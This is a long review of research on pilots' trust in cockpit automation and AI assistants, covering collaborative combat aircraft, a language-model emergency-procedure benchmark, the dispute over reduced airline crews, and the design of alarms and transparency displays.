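| Phase | Trust needed | What the pilots did or felt |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low | Sometimes took over because the software drove too gently |
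| Take-off | Rising with speed | Kept a hand over the disengage switch; a sudden nose-down movement after lift-off caused stress even if it was safe |
| Cruise | Lower and steady | Slowly gained trust as the software flew more smoothly and precisely than they did |
| Landing | Highest | Needed more trust as the aircraft moved about close to the ground |

A pilot can therefore take over because the situation has become more dangerous, without having lost any trust. The taxiing pilots fit the model less well. Wang and colleagues represent the pilots' impatience as a rise in the trust they needed, but it seems simpler to say they wanted to go faster. Someone counting disengagements would record both cases as distrust.

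During some tests, the aircraft had to rock back and forth at increasing speed so that engineers could measure its stability. Pilots knew that the software had finer control, but they still accepted larger and faster movements when they made them by hand than when the software made them, which looks like undertrust.

The trust curves are weak evidence because nobody recorded trust during the flights. The participants reconstructed it afterward, partly from their own disengagements and body language, so the curves can't independently confirm that low trust causes disengagements. Five of the paper's seven authors work for Ribbit. The analysis covers only normal flights, so it can't show how far a fault would reduce trust or how quickly trust would recover.

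### What the Army's aviators handed over

The 17 Army aviators in section 1 used automation about equally whether it was 70 or 90 percent reliable, and their trust scores didn't predict how they used it. Ranes and colleagues found that the type of task mattered much more. The aviators could hand any of four tasks to the automation whenever they liked, and each task came up in 68 trials altogether.

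| Task | Trials in which aviators handed it over unprompted |
|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 (87%) |
| Tracking a target | 51 (75%) |
| Communications | 25 (37%) |
| Monitoring the system | 24 (35%) |

The aviators mostly handed over tasks that needed continuous attention or adjustment. They filled in the trust checklist once per trial, so a single score covered the automation of all four tasks. An aviator who trusted it with tracking but not with the radio could have the same score as one who trusted it moderately with every task. This may be one reason the scores predicted so little. The scores did rise with the aviators' general willingness to trust technology, so they partly measured that disposition rather than anything about the automation.

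The automation also offered help when an aviator's performance slipped. Aviators rated their workload at 20.8 on average when they accepted these offers and 15.9 when they didn't. They were therefore most likely to accept help when they had the least time to check it, which is risky with a system that is wrong 30 percent of the time.

The automation was still worth using. Task scores were about one point higher for each additional 10 percent of the time it was on. The automation didn't make the aviators feel less busy, possibly because they kept watching it.

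An earlier Army experiment also failed to produce the expected difference in trust between a more and a less reliable aid. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 drone operators a target-identification aid that was either 70 or 90 percent accurate. The most tired operators trusted the 90 percent aid more than the other operators did, and the 70 percent aid less. But the 22 operators were divided between two aids and three levels of fatigue, so each group had only about four people.

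The difference between 70 and 90 percent is hard to notice in a short session. If each version acts ten times, the worse one will do at least as well as the better one about 19 percent of the time.

Operators can reject even reliable automation. Wilson and colleagues mention that operators of the Army's Shadow drone turn down its highly reliable automatic landing and land by hand, which involves a long checklist and more chances for human error.

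### One unreliable aircraft among four

A pilot directing several collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) has to decide how far to trust each of them. In 2009 Keller and Rice found that when one automated aid made errors, people also lost some trust in the reliable aids beside it. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, or contagion.

Joseph Lyons, who also studied F-16 pilots' trust in Auto GCAS, and his colleagues tested whether the pull-down effect occurs in experienced fighter pilots. Dolan's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (2024) covers their paper, *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*. Thirteen serving and retired pilots flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator, each with four CCAs. In four of the missions, one CCA made an error. Mator and Piper explain in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* that this CCA lagged behind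 the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot didn't report the error within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. After each mission, the pilot rated the CCAs and chose one to attack an important ground target.

Each pilot therefore saw 12 reliable aircraft flying alongside a faulty one and 8 in formations with no fault. The researchers found no significant pull-down effect, meaning that pilots did not trust the reliable CCAs significantly less when another CCA had made an error. The faulty aircraft did add to the pilots' workload.

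The researchers also tried to get pilots to distinguish between the aircraft. In some missions all four had the same name, "SNAKE" or "LION", and in others there were two of each, with suggestions that their capabilities differed. The naming had no significant effect either, but there was no measurable pull-down for it to prevent. Lyons also thought the mission may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the difference between the aircraft.

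The study doesn't rule out a modest effect. If the fall in trust varied between pilots with a standard deviation of one point on the seven-point scale, the researchers would probably have detected an average fall of 0.85 points or more with 13 pilots, but would probably have missed a fall of half a point. The error was also mild. A more serious error, such as a CCA firing at the wrong target, might well have damaged trust in the other three. Lyons himself warned against relying on a single small study.

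When one autonomous aircraft makes an error, it can be reasonable for a pilot to trust the others less, because they may run the same software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the fault is limited to one aircraft and a 20 percent chance that it is in shared software. In the first case, each of the other aircraft will fail on 2 percent of missions, and in the second, on 30 percent. The pilot should now expect each of them to fail on 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6 percent of missions, so it would be a mistake to trust them as much as before.

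Names would help pilots only if they reflected real differences between aircraft, such as different software. The Air Force's first two Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) designs use different software for tactics, with General Atomics' aircraft flying a system from Collins Aerospace and Anduril's flying one from Shield AI. A tactical error by one aircraft should therefore lower a pilot's trust in others of the same design more than in the other company's aircraft.

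### First impressions of a wingman's advice

Reliability had a much clearer effect in an experiment where participants found out after each decision whether they had been right. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience in an F-16 simulator, where they used a tablet to direct four CCAs against enemy air defences. On each mission, the CCAs combined their sensor data to judge whether each of five contacts was a real target or a decoy, and gave each a confidence score. Participants could also check the data from individual aircraft.

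| Mission | Accuracy of the five scores | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three wrong, then two right | Low |
| 2 | All right | High |
| 3 | Three right, then two wrong | High |
| 4 | All wrong | Low |

Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.82 on the two missions that began with good advice and 2.37 on the two that began with bad advice. Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first few recommendations anchored trust and that later changes in accuracy made little difference. In combat, a pilot who had received three good recommendations might then accept two bad ones.

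Mission 3 also had one more correct score than mission 1, which could explain some of the difference between them. A bigger problem is that the paper's table of the experimental design gives different sequences for two of the missions than the results section does. According to the table, all five scores on mission 3 were wrong, and it would be very strange if participants trusted them. The description in the results makes more sense, but the finding about first impressions needs to be replicated. Both researchers work for CAE, a simulation company that funded the study.

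The effect of accuracy is easier to believe. Participants complied with the recommendations more on missions that began with good advice. It is much easier to tell perfect advice from entirely wrong advice than to tell 90 percent reliability from 70 percent, particularly when feedback follows every decision. Real pilots may wait much longer to find out whether a CCA was right about a target.

### CCAs in 2026

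The Air Force wants at least 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). In an April 2026 exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California, operational airmen rather than engineers or test pilots controlled one, Anduril's YFQ-44A, from a rugged laptop on the ground (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*). In early October, an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). By November, CCAs had flown in formation and practised tactics for air combat beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

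These reports describe what the aircraft did rather than how much the crews trusted them. Cantwell's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (2026), an account of a panel of Air Force officers, briefly discusses trust. The officers said that pilots at first wanted as much information and detailed control as possible, but grew more confident and asked for less data after repeated practice, especially in virtual environments. The officers welcomed this because it reduced the pilots' mental load.

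Pilots who ask for less data could have learned which information matters, or they could be starting to become complacent, as the Royal Majesty's officers did. The panel offered no measurements to distinguish the two, and its members were responsible for making the programme work.

The officers also pointed out that every crew in a large formation has to trust a CCA, not only the pilot directing it. The other crews rely on it to stay in its assigned airspace, and they may have had much less practice with it.

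The Air Force plans to update the tactical software quickly. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that flew the April exercise, wants crews to fly, criticise the software and have an improved version the next day. That should fix faults sooner, but it also makes a crew's experience a less reliable guide to how the software will behave, because a crew that has just learned when it makes mistakes may then fly with a version that makes different ones.

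The Air Force has partly allowed for this by separating the software that keeps the aircraft flying safely from the software that chooses tactics, so engineers can change the tactics without touching the flight controls. Pilots could then reasonably keep trusting a new version to fly safely. But the tactics software also handles basic behaviours such as holding position and avoiding other traffic, so after each update pilots would have reason to be cautious about those as well as tactics.

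## AI assistants and smaller crews in the airline cockpit

AI software may replace an airline pilot's colleague, whereas it may give a fighter pilot extra aircraft to direct. Several projects are testing assistants that keep track of air traffic controllers' instructions, look up emergency procedures or suggest where to divert. Some project teams also hope that airliners could then fly with one pilot for part or all of a flight, instead of the two who now check each other's work. Pilots can object to the assistant, to flying without a second pilot or to both, and it is hard to tell which from most of the research.

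### AIR-DA

Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed the Airborne Digital Assistant (AIR-DA) in JARVIS, an EU-funded research project. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) tested it with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator between 29 September and 30 October 2025. Each pilot flew three scenarios, once with the assistant and once without.

| Phase of flight | What AIR-DA does |
|---|---|
| Taxiing and take-off | Follows the pilot's radio conversation with controllers and helps with their instructions and clearances |
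| Cruise | Supports the pilot's awareness of the situation and decisions about the rest of the flight |
| Arrival | Helps prepare for the approach and landing |

The researchers recorded the pilots' gaze, decisions, workload and situational awareness. Afterwards they asked the pilots how they had used AIR-DA and how much they trusted it.

One of DLR's questions was how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it sufficiently. The design DLR describes doesn't suit this question, because it compares working with the assistant to working without it. The researchers would have needed to compare versions of the assistant that gave pilots more or less information about the AI. The comparison they did make is also better for measuring workload and awareness than trust, since pilots can't rate their trust in an assistant they don't have.

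DLR was still evaluating the data in November 2025, and *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article on the EU's research database CORDIS, describes the project team as doing the same. Neither account includes results on trust, workload or awareness. CORDIS has since listed a validation report for each of the project's three assistants, which are for pilots, air traffic controllers and airports.

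DLR compared levels of disclosure in another assistant, the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), which monitors conditions along the route and suggests alternate airports. In *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, Ternus (2026) reports that the more transparent version did not necessarily raise trust, but helped pilots judge whether their trust was appropriate. Helping pilots make that judgment is a better aim than "sufficient" trust, though they can be sure their trust is appropriate and still be wrong. A thesis by Ternus (2024) describes an IPAS experiment in which 18 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator each saw only one version. If the 2026 poster reports the same experiment, each version had about nine pilots, and only a very large difference in trust would have shown up.

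### The Stanford assistant

Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested an AI assistant in a real aircraft. The assistant runs on an iPad and searches the aircraft's documents when something goes wrong, so that pilots don't have to leaf through checklists and manuals. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) reports that 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25 business jet through two scenarios, with and without the assistant. The researchers wanted to know how it affected the pilots' workload, decisions and diagnosis of confusing faults.

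The team was still analysing the results in January 2026, so the Learjet flights can't yet show whether the assistant helped. One member of the test team said he had learned from the flights what information pilots trusted and what they asked next under pressure. FlightGlobal describes the 24 participants as test pilot students. People who are learning to find faults in aircraft may question an assistant more than a tired airline crew would. Beach doesn't mention any flight in which the assistant deliberately gave a wrong answer, which would have been the most direct test of whether pilots trusted it too much.

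The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in an earlier assistant from the same laboratory, built for a simulated Airbus A320neo. The Learjet version may differ in detail.

1. Software converts the manuals to text and cuts the text into short, overlapping pieces.
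2. A language model turns each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Pieces about similar subjects get similar numbers.
3. When a warning goes off or the pilot asks a question, the system makes an embedding of the query and picks the ten pieces that match it best.
4. It sends these to a second language model, along with live flight data, the aircraft's warning messages, and the runways and weather at nearby airports.
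5. That model writes a short recommendation, and the pilot can ask follow-up questions.

Three professional pilots tried LeRAAT in two simulated emergencies. In one, the fuel in the two wings became unbalanced on the way from Miami to San Francisco. LeRAAT identified a possible leak and ranked the airports the crew could divert to. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on the approach to Seattle in bad weather, and LeRAAT advised the pilot to go ahead and land because more systems might fail if the flight continued.

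All three pilots valued the assistant's help with choosing an airport and wanted to speak to it instead of typing. Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed its instructions resolved the situation faster than those who didn't. This is anecdotal evidence from three pilots, and a pilot who accepts a recommendation without checking it will also be fast.

### Fluent answers that are wrong

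Daphne-AT, the spacecraft assistant, could name the wrong fault, but it drew its procedures from a database that people had compiled. A language model composes its answer, so it can produce a procedure that is in no manual and word it as confidently as a correct one. Schlichting and colleagues acknowledge that these inventions, called hallucinations, are hard to identify without a separate check. Needing that check defeats the purpose of asking the model for facts.

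Retrieval reduces this problem by giving the model the relevant text, but doesn't remove it. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval systems, cites legal research tools that still had hallucination rates of up to 33 percent despite using retrieval. A cockpit assistant might do better, because an aircraft manual is much smaller and tidier than a body of law. But the review's explanations for such errors could apply to manuals too. The retrieved passages may be on the right subject without containing enough to answer the question, they may conflict, or the model may overlook something in the middle of a long input.

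An assistant can also mislead a crew by quoting the manual accurately but omitting a relevant warning. Suppose one page says to correct a fuel imbalance by opening a valve between the tanks, and another says never to open it if fuel is leaking. A search for "fuel imbalance" might return only the first page. If a crew with a leak followed that instruction, they could lose fuel from both wings.

Checking the assistant's answers takes up some of the time the assistant is supposed to save. In a made-up example, a pilot needs 40 seconds to find the right page by hand, and the assistant answers in 5. If the answer links to its source and reading that takes 15 seconds, the pilot still finishes in half the time. If it gives no source, a pilot who checks needs 45 seconds, which is longer than using the manual alone. Many pilots would probably skip the check when there is no source. The Army aviators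 in the previous section were most likely to accept the automation's help when they were busiest.

In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models carry out emergency procedures. They gave 12 models the job of the pilot who monitors the aircraft while another pilot flies. The models could read instruments and set switches in two simulated light aircraft, a single-engine Cessna and a twin-engine Piper. Each model made three attempts at each of 73 tasks, such as restarting an engine or dealing with an electrical fire. An attempt counted as a success only if the model achieved every goal and broke no safety rule.

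The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6 percent of its 219 runs, and the worst in 12.3 percent. In 54 of its 60 failed runs, the best model stayed within the safety rules but didn't finish the procedure, and in the other 6 it broke a rule. A crew with a checklist would have a fair chance of noticing a missing step.

Success in one run did not reliably predict success in the next. GPT-5.6-sol completed only 39 of the 73 tasks correctly in all three runs. Crews can work around a consistent fault, but a pilot who has practised an engine restart successfully with a language model may still find that it leaves out a step during a real restart.

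The wrong answers that came with a reason may be harder to catch, because the reasons sound like something a sensible pilot might say. After an electrical fire in the Cessna, one model left the standby battery off because switching it off had been "part of the electrical fire procedure", although the handbook required it to be on when restoring power. Another model called an active fire warning "likely a latched warning from the event", meaning that the fire was out and the light had stayed on.

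Yuan and colleagues found signs that these errors don't decrease as quickly as plain slips when models improve. Across the four models they examined, from weakest to strongest, mistakes without a stated reason fell from 526 to 114, while mistakes with one stayed between 117 and 164. They also compared 20 tasks from the procedures where several models had made the same plausible mistake with 20 others that were equally hard for the weakest models. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 80 percent of its runs on the comparison tasks but only 40 percent on the tasks with a shared mistake.

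If this pattern holds, a better assistant will be wrong less often, but a larger share of its remaining errors will sound right. Pilots would get less practice at catching errors, and the errors would be harder to catch. The evidence is limited, because the analysis of reasons covers only four models and more capable ones have appeared since. The models also worked without the aircraft's handbook, and an assistant given the correct page would probably avoid many of these mistakes.

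### The dispute over smaller crews

Early airliners carried up to five people in the cockpit, including a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Better equipment made those three jobs unnecessary. *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation* (Kranich, Sen and Pötters, 2026) describes two proposals for reducing the crew further. Under extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would leave the cockpit to rest during the cruise and return for the approach and landing. Under single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be on board for the whole flight.

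Supporters argue that smaller crews would make airlines more flexible and efficient and ease a forecast shortage of pilots. If one pilot could rest during the cruise, airlines might need fewer of the extra pilots they now carry on long flights. The cruise is also a natural place to start, because pilots usually have less to do then than near the ground.

Pilots' associations argue that a second pilot is most valuable when something unusual happens. Kranich and colleagues cite concerns from the North American union ALPA and the international federation IFALPA about workload, the reliability of the automation, and the loss of a human backup in an emergency. The campaign against single-pilot operations extends beyond pilots, and ALPA titled its October 2024 announcement "Global Transport Workers Unite Against Single-Pilot Operations".

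Past cuts in cockpit crews are weaker support for moving to a single pilot than they seem, because each one left at least two people who could notice each other's mistakes. Removing the second pilot takes away that check as well as help with the work.

DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025) reports tests with 14 airline pilots of a "virtual co-pilot" and a "remote co-pilot", and concludes that both have great potential to reduce the workload of today's crews. This is encouraging for two-pilot crews but less informative about a lone pilot, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. If two pilots are each busy 40 percent of the time in the cruise, and an assistant does a quarter of their combined work, a single pilot would be busy 60 percent of the time. In an emergency that keeps both pilots busy 80 percent of the time, a lone pilot with the same assistant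 would have 120 percent of the work one person can do. A resting colleague could help, but only after waking up, reaching the cockpit and finding out what was wrong.

A lone pilot may also fall asleep or become ill. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes a digital co-pilot, flown in the DARWIN project, that responds to both. When it detected simulated drowsiness, it gave several levels of alert and took over some of the pilot's tasks. In response to simulated incapacitation, it started an emergency automatic landing. Such a system has to be right about the pilot's condition. On its first real emergency flight, Garmin Autoland reported "pilot incapacitation" by radio although, according to the operator, both pilots were well and watching.

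Any of these arrangements must be as safe as flying with two pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has run a research project on how to assess the risks of both proposals. Airlines could hardly prove equal safety by trying smaller crews and counting accidents. Schlichting and colleagues give the accident rate in modern aviation as one per 1.6 million flights. Even a trial with no accidents would need about 4.8 million flights to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was no worse than that. Regulators will therefore have to rely largely on simulators, studies of particular failures and the design of the automation. According to CORDIS, the JARVIS partners are working with regulators, including EASA, on methods for assuring the AI and designing its teamwork with people.

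### How pilots answered in 2026

Kranich and colleagues surveyed 125 active, former and trainee commercial pilots about smaller crews, and 101 rejected them. Average acceptance was 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 5. The pilots were less opposed to one pilot resting during the cruise (2.12) than to a single pilot throughout the flight (1.59).

In written answers, the respondents mostly gave safety reasons. They wanted another person to cross-check their decisions and thought a lone pilot would be overloaded and tired. Many called automation valuable support that couldn't replace a second pilot. They would accept resting during the cruise only under conditions such as highly reliable automation, transparent systems and effective help from the ground.

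The survey also measured how acceptance varied with other factors:

| Factor | Correlation with acceptance | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation | 0.32 | 0.15 to 0.47 |
| Age | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.03 |
| Flight experience | −0.09 | −0.26 to 0.09 |
| Job insecurity | −0.07 | −0.25 to 0.10 |

(The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the number of respondents.)

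Kranich and colleagues conclude that pilots' judgements about safety drive acceptance more than career concerns do, but the figures don't justify such a firm conclusion. The job insecurity scale was unreliable at first, and its consistency was only just acceptable after the researchers dropped a question. A noisy scale makes a real link look weaker than it is. The data are also compatible with a correlation of −0.25 for job insecurity, which would be stronger than the lowest plausible value for trust.

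Acceptance fell with age, which gives some support to their conclusion that jobs are not the main worry. If jobs were the main worry, one would expect younger pilots to be more hostile, because pilots near retirement have little to fear from a change that may be years away. But older pilots may also identify more strongly with the profession, or have spent longer in the unions that oppose the plan.

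### Distrust of the assistant or of the roster

Distrust of automation probably explains some of the pilots' opposition to smaller crews, but not most of it. If it were the main reason, the pilots who trusted automation most should be willing to accept smaller crews. But with the survey's correlation of 0.32 between trust and acceptance, a pilot whose trust was two standard deviations above average would be expected to score about 2.4 for acceptance, still below the neutral mark of 3.

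That estimate assumes that acceptance rises steadily with trust, and few pilots are that trusting. The survey also asked about trust in automation generally, so a pilot may have answered with an autopilot in mind and think quite differently about a language model that gives advice in an emergency. Participants in the simulator tests had at least used an assistant, but those tests don't separate their opinion of it from their views on how it might affect their jobs.

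JARVIS's own descriptions of its assistant invite confusion. The project's summary on CORDIS calls AIR-DA an "enabler for reduced crew operations and single pilot operations", while its coordinator, Stefano Riverso, says in CORDIS's *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation* that "our digital assistants don't replace humans". The two statements are compatible, since an assistant can work alongside a pilot and still let an airline roster one fewer. But pilots who have read both have reason to wonder whether rating the assistant favourably would help bring about smaller crews.

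Distrust of an AI assistant is also a good reason to oppose smaller crews. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant gives a wrong answer in 20 out of 1,000 emergencies, and that a pilot working alone catches 60 percent of wrong answers. The lone pilot would act on 8 of them. A second pilot who checks independently and equally well would catch most of those, leaving about 3. The more often the assistant is wrong, the more mistakes the second pilot prevents.

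The second check can catch fewer errors if the pilots influence each other. If the second pilot catches only 30 percent of the errors that got through, having already heard the first accept the answer, between 5 and 6 errors remain. On the Royal Majesty, several people checked the ship's position, but all relied on the same GPS receiver. Two pilots reading the same recommendation from the same screen could fail in the same way.

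An experiment could separate the two objections better than another survey. Researchers would give every pilot the same assistant, but tell half that it was for two-pilot crews and the rest that it would let one pilot leave the cockpit. If the second group gave it lower trust ratings but used it just as much, the ratings would partly reflect opposition to the staffing plan. The assistant should also give a few wrong answers, to show whether either group caught more of them. The AIR-DA study already recorded pilots' eye movements, decisions and opinions, so researchers would need to add only the two explanations and the wrong answers.

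## Design measures that change trust, compared

A design change that makes a crew trust its system more can also make the crew less safe. The crew in section 1 rejected 30 of 100 recommendations, of which 25 were right and 5 wrong. Suppose a new display leads it to reject only 10, of which 8 are right and 2 wrong. The crew now rejects 8 right recommendations instead of 25 (disuse), but accepts 8 wrong ones instead of 5 (misuse). If the two kinds of error do equal harm, total harm falls from 30 units to 16, but if misuse is ten times as harmful, it rises from 75 to 88. A trust questionnaire would probably show the same rise in trust in both cases.

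The most useful experiments therefore include some wrong advice or false alarms and count how people respond to them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and a warning system detects it 99 percent of the time but gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the remaining checks. In 100,000 checks, the danger is present 100 times, and the system catches it 99 times. The other 99,900 checks produce 999 false alarms. The crew hears 1,098 alerts, of which 99, or about 9 percent, are true.

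Catching more of the dangers would hardly help, because even a system that caught every one would raise the same 999 false alarms. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, uses this arithmetic to explain why developers and operators can disagree about the same system. Developers look at the share of threats it catches, while operators notice how many of its alarms are real. In her invented example, a scanner checks 10,100 pieces of air cargo, 100 of which contain explosives. It catches 90 of them, which pleases the developers, but it also gives false alarms on 5 percent of the 10,000 harmless pieces, so only 15 percent of its alarms are real.

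Operators sometimes silence alarms. Cazares recounts that in 1987, someone on a US warship off Bahrain turned off an audible alarm because the beeping bothered him. The radar operator was looking away when the system displayed a warning of an approaching Iraqi jet, and the attack killed 37 sailors.

One remedy is to have a second, more expensive system check everything that sets off the first. In the cargo example, it examines only 590 items, of which 90 are dangerous, so dangerous items are no longer rare among those it checks. It gives an alarm for 88 of them and for 20 of the harmless items, so 81 percent of the final alarms are true. However, the two systems together miss 12 threats, compared with 10 for the first alone. The second system also has to make different mistakes from the first. The Royal Majesty's several position checks failed together because they used the same GPS data.

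Designers can also delay an alert or intervention until the danger is more certain, as Auto GCAS does, but a crew that has to diagnose a problem needs more than a second and a half of warning.

### False alarms and missed alarms

An alert that is true only 9 percent of the time can still be worth responding to. There are about ten false alerts for each true one, so responding to all of them is worthwhile if ignoring a real danger does more than ten times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. Ignoring an incoming missile easily does that much harm.

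In *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation* (2010, though the report dates from 1998), Cafarelli and Hansman studied US Air Force F-16 pilots in a realistic simulator. The pilots flew combat and non-combat missions with a missile warning sensor that had two levels of automation and one of three false-alarm rates. As false alarms increased, the pilots trusted the sensor less, chose the lower level of automation, reacted more slowly to alerts and were hit by more missiles.

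Even pilots who expressed little trust preferred some automation to switching the sensor off. Cafarelli and Hansman attribute this to the balance of benefits and drawbacks and to the difficulty and danger of the task.

The pilots were right to trust the sensor less when it gave more false alarms, since it was less reliable. But the higher level of automation improved survival in these scenarios, so pilots who chose the lower level because of the false alarms may have given up protection they needed, even if their trust matched the sensor's reliability.

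Alarms that miss dangers do a different kind of damage, because the crew can no longer assume that silence means safety. The crew has to keep checking for itself, which leaves less attention for other work.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, compared the two problems in a pair of experiments with student pilots. The students used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target, a stand-in for flying, while they watched a traffic display for aircraft that would pass within 3 miles. In both experiments the standard two-level alert was wrong for 20 of every 80 aircraft, but the errors differed:

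| | Missed conflicts | False alarms | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 10 | 10 | 36 |
| Second experiment | 4 | 16 | 42 |

When false alarms were more frequent, the students complied less with the alerts but judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the joystick task. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers can justify some extra false alarms to avoid misses.

This doesn't contradict the F-16 study, because the false alarms in the second experiment replaced misses and real conflicts were common. More than half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course, so 72 percent of the alerts were true even in the second experiment. If only 1 in 1,000 aircraft had been in conflict, about 1 in 500 alerts from the same system would have been true. Few pilots would keep responding to such a system, so designers shouldn't assume that four false alarms for each miss is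 a good ratio in a real cockpit.

### What a transparent system shows

A transparent system lets the crew see more than its conclusion. Researchers often use a three-level model that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, with the system's goals at the first level, its reasons at the second and the results it expects at the third. Its confidence overlaps with the third level, but it is easier to treat separately. A program that proposes diversion airports might show the following:

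| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| What it is doing | Looking for the nearest airport with a long enough runway |
| Why it recommends this | The closest airport has a strong crosswind |
| What it expects | Landing in 25 minutes with 40 minutes of fuel left |
| How sure it is | 80 percent sure that this is the best choice |

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports one of the larger experiments. A program advised 131 students which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, and its advice was right 75 percent of the time. On half the missions, the students saw only how much weight the program gave to speed, fuel and being hard to detect. On the other half, they also saw how it had scored each vehicle and allowed for conditions such as rain. About half the students were also told, on every mission, how confident the program was.

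| Change | Accepting right advice | Rejecting wrong advice | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| More transparency | Better | No clear change | Higher |
| Adding confidence information | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Low rather than high confidence on a mission | Worse | Better | Not measured by mission |

With the more transparent display, the students also decided faster and found the work easier. They made fewer errors of disuse and apparently no more of misuse, so their reliance matched the program's reliability better. But they became more inclined to agree with the program in general, and the display didn't help them catch its mistakes.

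This is disappointing because the mistakes were visible. If the program had overlooked the rain, for example, its graph had no rain symbol. The students may not have looked closely enough to notice, or may have treated a detailed display as a sign of careful work. In an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which the article cites, more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

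Extra information can also hinder operators. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do four cockpit-like tasks at once, with automation that could take over some of them. A display that showed the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload and did not significantly raise their trust. They understood the situation better and anticipated more of what would happen next with a plainer display. Vogl and colleagues recommend using the plainer display by default and showing the details when the pilot asks for them or at suitable phases of a mission.

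The two experiments differed in ways that could explain the contrast. The students had up to 25 seconds for a single decision, and the extra information was directly relevant to it. The aviators had four tasks running and another panel to watch. A captain choosing a diversion airport during a quiet cruise is more like the students, and one handling an engine failure is more like the aviators.

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, since an average can combine displays that helped with displays that distracted, and other reviews have been more favourable. For AI advice more broadly, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations added nothing beyond the AI's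 prediction. It also cites an experiment where explanations made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations that Daphne-AT's developers want to give astronauts could likewise lead them to accept wrong advice.

The content of an explanation may matter more than its length. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* mentions research in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could verify a claim themselves. A link to the right page of a manual would let them do that, but a fluent argument might not. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) found that people who used an AI to predict incomes had better calibrated trust when it conveyed its strengths and weaknesses. Crews could learn a system's strengths and weaknesses before a flight, when they have time to absorb them.

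*Deciphering automation transparency* also raises the possibility of giving operators the additional information without a recommendation. They would then have to reach their own decision, with no answer to accept uncritically. A crew with only seconds to act would probably still need the recommendation.

Crews tend to ask for transparency. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Transparency about autonomous military systems is critical to acceptance, research says* describes interviews with 47 active-duty military students, in which transparency came out as more critical to accepting an autonomous system than its usefulness or ease of use. This is a good reason to expect less resistance to transparent systems, but not to expect crews to use them correctly.

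### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows the system's estimate of how likely its current recommendation is to be right, as a number, word or colour. It is meant to let the crew accept high-confidence recommendations quickly and spend its time checking the rest.

The students who received confidence information knew that "highly confident" meant 90 percent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 percent. When the program's advice was labelled "somewhat confident", they took longer and rejected more of it, both right and wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so they did no better overall than students who never saw the labels.

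A student can easily do worse by being sceptical of the program's advice. If each label appears on half of 100 missions, the program is right on 45 of the "highly confident" missions and 30 of the others. A student who accepts all the advice gets 75 right, while one who automatically rejects the less confident advice gets 65 (45 + 20), because that advice is still right 60 percent of the time. The label is useful only if it prompts the student to check the advice well enough to tell whether it is right.

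Pilots did better in a study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), which *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* discusses. A system advised them on in-flight icing, and those who saw its current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But its low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it. Some reported doing so, although rejecting all low-confidence advice would have hurt the students' performance.

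Some studies of graded alarms support the idea that confidence levels are more valuable to people who are too busy to check everything, but Wickens and Colcombe's results don't. Their student pilots were busy, yet a three-level alert with a "maybe" category was no better overall than a two-level one. In the first experiment, the extra level sped up responses when the joystick task was easy and slowed them when it was hard.

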